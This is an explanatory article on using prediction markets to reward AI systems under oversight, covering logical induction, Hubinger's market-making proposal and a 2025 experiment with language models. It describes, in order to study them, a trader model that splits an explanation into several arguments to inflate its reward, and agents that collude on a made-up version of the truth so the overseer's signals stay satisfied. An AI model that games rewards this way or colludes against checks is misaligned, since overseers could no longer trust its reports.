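The fourth gap matters most to an overseer who wants to use wealth as a reward. Suppose a Newtonian trader holds 60% of the wealth in a market and an Aristotelian trader holds 1%. The Newtonian trader then splits its wealth equally among 100 versions of itself that differ only in the tenth decimal place of the gravitational constant. Each version holds 0.6%, less than the Aristotelian trader, although each is practically as close to the truth as the original. A training system that rewarded wealth would therefore penalize a theory for being split into many near-identical versions.

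Grouping similar traders and adding up their wealth would fix this case. But someone has to decide which theories are similar enough to group, and Ngo thinks this only moves the problem up a level. For example, if Newton's and Einstein's theories are grouped because they agree about falling stones, the group's total wealth doesn't show which theory is better.

Ngo also worries that traders who bet against the consensus could overtake traders who are more often right. Suppose 20 events are each priced at 0.99, and all of them happen. A conformist trader agrees with the price each time, while a contrarian says 0.95. The next event is priced at 0.05, and it happens too. The conformist agrees with that price as well, but the contrarian says 0.5. The conformist was closer on 20 of the 21 questions and ends with the wealth it started with. The contrarian lost more than half its money on the first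 20 questions but multiplied the rest by ten on the last, so it ends with 4.4 times its starting wealth. Whether this is a fault depends on what the market is meant to reward. The contrarian also has the better total log score, and an overseer who cares most about surprises may want to reward it more.

Ngo suggests asking what the concept of a degree of truth is for. It might measure how far to let a model guide action, rather than following habit or tradition. Two good theories can both deserve that trust, so they compete less than they would if they were betting for money. He leaves open how to tell whether a trader has a model.

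### Where the starting money comes from

A commenter under Ngo's post raised a more technical objection. The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues scales down the trades of the program in place k on a list by a factor of 2ᵏ, and it works with any computable list that contains all the programs. If a Newtonian trader is in place 10 on one list and place 1,000 on another, its starting weight differs by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸, yet both lists produce markets that meet the criterion. The commenter concludes that the amounts can't mean very much. The algorithm also keeps computing every trader it has reached, however badly the trader has done, whereas scientists eventually stop considering a failed theory.

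Bayesian priors are open to a similar complaint, though Scientist AI ties them to the length of a theory. An overseer could avoid relying on the starting amounts by rewarding a trader's return, its final wealth divided by its initial wealth. If a trader follows the Kelly rule, its return depends only on its log score and the log score of the prices. Rewarding returns would also solve the problem of the hundred versions of Newton, since each would earn practically the same return as the original. But the return would still depend on when the trader joined and on the prices other traders had already set.

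### Payment before the test

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger instead values markets because they can reward an idea early. He treats the history of science as a model for scalable oversight, since scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could check beforehand. He compares four ways they did so with ways of training AI.

| In science | In training AI | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
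| Experiments and practical problems show which ideas work | Rewards based on outcomes | Essential, but gives no reason to share a discovery, and some fields advance without new experiments |
| Researchers judge one another's work | Rewards from a grader, or from the judge of a debate | Sceptical, because people learn to produce results that look interesting |
| People work on a problem in good faith for years and share what they find | Giving a model a long time to think, then training it on what it worked out | Strongly in favour, though how to make this a training procedure is an open question |
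| Investors back ideas they expect to succeed | Training models to forecast, then rewarding ideas that change the forecasts | Works very well for people, but researchers have hardly explored it for AI |

A market can pay a trader for a theory before the theory's prediction is tested. Suppose a market in 1916 sells a share for 5 cents that pays $1 if the Sun bends starlight by the amount Einstein predicted. A trader that has worked through general relativity buys 100 shares for $5, then publishes the calculation that gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds without adjusting anything. This convinces other traders, who bid the price up to 30 cents. The trader sells for $30, a profit of $25, three years before astronomers measure the bending at the eclipse of 1919. The trader couldn't profit by betting on Mercury's orbit itself, because everyone already knew about it, but could profit from explaining it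 because the explanation raised the price of a bet on an open question.

The money comes from buyers who expect to be paid in 1919. They will lose it if the calculation gives the wrong prediction, so they have a reason to check the calculation. A trader with a persuasive but false theory could also profit by selling before the eclipse, and only the buyers' scepticism would prevent this.

If no test will ever take place, a buyer can only hope to sell to someone else, and the price need not have anything to do with the truth. In logical induction, trading still forces prices to be consistent with one another. Suppose the theorem prover will never settle either of two sentences, but will eventually prove that at least one of them is true. If they cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5 and be sure of holding at least $10 worth. Such trades don't force prices to match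 the truth, however, and the price of a sentence that nobody can prove or refute settles strictly between 0 and $1.

### Market making with a human's opinion as the outcome

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposed a market that needs no test, because it settles on what a person ends up believing. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. One AI system, the market maker, predicts how likely the person will be to answer yes at the end of the procedure.
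2. Another, the trader, writes an argument to shift that prediction as far as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and answers. The market maker's reward depends on how well each of its predictions matched that answer, and the trader's on how far each argument moved the prediction.

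After training, the overseer keeps the market maker and discards the trader. A well-trained market maker should immediately give the answer the person would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

The trader must care only about its next argument. Suppose the question is whether satellite clocks keep time with clocks on the ground, and the market maker's prediction starts at 0.9. A complete explanation would move the prediction to 0.05, for a reward of 0.85. A trader that plans ahead could earn more by splitting the explanation into three arguments. It could first mention only that weaker gravity speeds the clocks up, moving the prediction to 0.3, then that orbital speed slows them down, moving it back to 0.6, and finally that gravity has the larger effect, moving it to 0.05. The three arguments earn 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.55 = 1.45. Hubinger hopes that researchers can detect such planning more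 easily here than in debate, where a system has to plan several moves ahead anyway.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure with existing language models. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and the researchers compared its last answer with its first. On questions about common misconceptions, average accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points for the GPT models, 5.0 for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen. On questions about justice, it rose by 10.0 points for Qwen but fell by about 1 point for the other two families. Two of the GPT models did worse on four of the five question sets. Every question had a known answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person's final opinion is wrong.

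Hubinger accepts that the market could settle on a false answer if false arguments persuade people better than true ones. A commenter raised a further difficulty about long calculations. If a person can add only two numbers at a time, checking the sum of a thousand numbers takes about a thousand steps, whereas a debate needs only about ten. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own answers for the two halves of the list. The commenter answered that two false answers could then support each other. The trader might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2.

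Such circles can't form if every claim rests on simpler ones that the person can eventually check. That is easy to arrange for sums, but a theory of the economy has no obvious order from simple claims to complex ones.

### A trickle of tests

The same circularity can arise in a group of AI systems. A researcher who studies markets for AI mathematics raised this in reply to Hubinger's comparison with science. They picture all possible claims and arguments as a network, in which agents uncover new pieces and signal to each other which ones helped. If the reward depends only on those signals, the agents can replace the real network with any made-up version that they all apply consistently and earn the same reward. For instance, they could all trade as if a group of units in a neural network detected sarcasm when it actually detects quotation marks.

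The proposed remedy is to use experiments to settle a few of the claims over time and base part of the rewards on the results. In the sarcasm example, the overseer could feed the network plain statements in quotation marks and reward whoever had bet that the units would respond. The researcher described the remedy as a hypothesis and had not yet tested it, even on artificial data.

The few claims that get tested must also pay enough to make honest bets worthwhile. Suppose shares in a false claim trade at 90 cents, and the overseer tests one claim in 100 at random and cancels all trades on the others. An agent that sells a share then expects to gain 0.9 cents. If it can earn 5 cents per claim by going along with the group, it will do better to keep trading as if the claim were true. The overseer would have to raise the stakes on tested claims about sixfold or test more claims, and neither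 would help with a claim that no experiment bears on.

### A Newtonian trader in 1800, 1900 and 1920

The table shows how one bet on each of five events would change the wealth of a Newtonian trader that follows the Kelly rule. The credences and prices are invented.

| Year | Event | Newtonian credence | Price | Did it happen? | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Mars appears within a tenth of a degree of Newton's prediction | 0.999 | 0.99 | Yes | 1.009 |
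| 1900 | Mercury's perihelion keeps advancing at the measured rate | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | 1 |
| 1900 | The next search finds Vulcan | 0.20 | 0.05 | No | 0.84 |
| 1920 | Astronomers have found that starlight bends by Einstein's amount | 0.05 | 0.14 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 1920 | A dropped stone lands when both theories predict | 0.999 | 0.999 | Yes | 1 |

By 1800, a trader that had long bet on Newton's laws would be rich from bets it won when fewer people believed them. It would earn little from new bets, because nearly everyone would agree with it. A trader that bet against Newton's laws at speeds near that of light would have been right, but would have had to wait about a century for an experiment to settle the bet.

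In 1900 the Newtonian trader could correct its prediction for Mercury by hand and lose nothing, just as it could under a scoring rule. Betting on Vulcan would cost it money gradually, leaving it with 42% of its wealth after five failed searches at these odds. Astronomers would have wanted a score to treat an unseen planet in roughly this way.

The price of 0.14 for the bending of starlight assumes that Newtonian traders hold 90% of the money and Einsteinian traders, with a credence of 0.95, hold 10%. After the eclipse, the Newtonians hold 32%. A Newtonian trader that had bet only on slow bodies in weak gravity would have kept all its money. Newton's laws predicted the behavior of stones and bridges as well in 1920 as in 1800, but this trader could no longer win money from the Einsteinians by betting on them, because the Einsteinians would offer the same odds.
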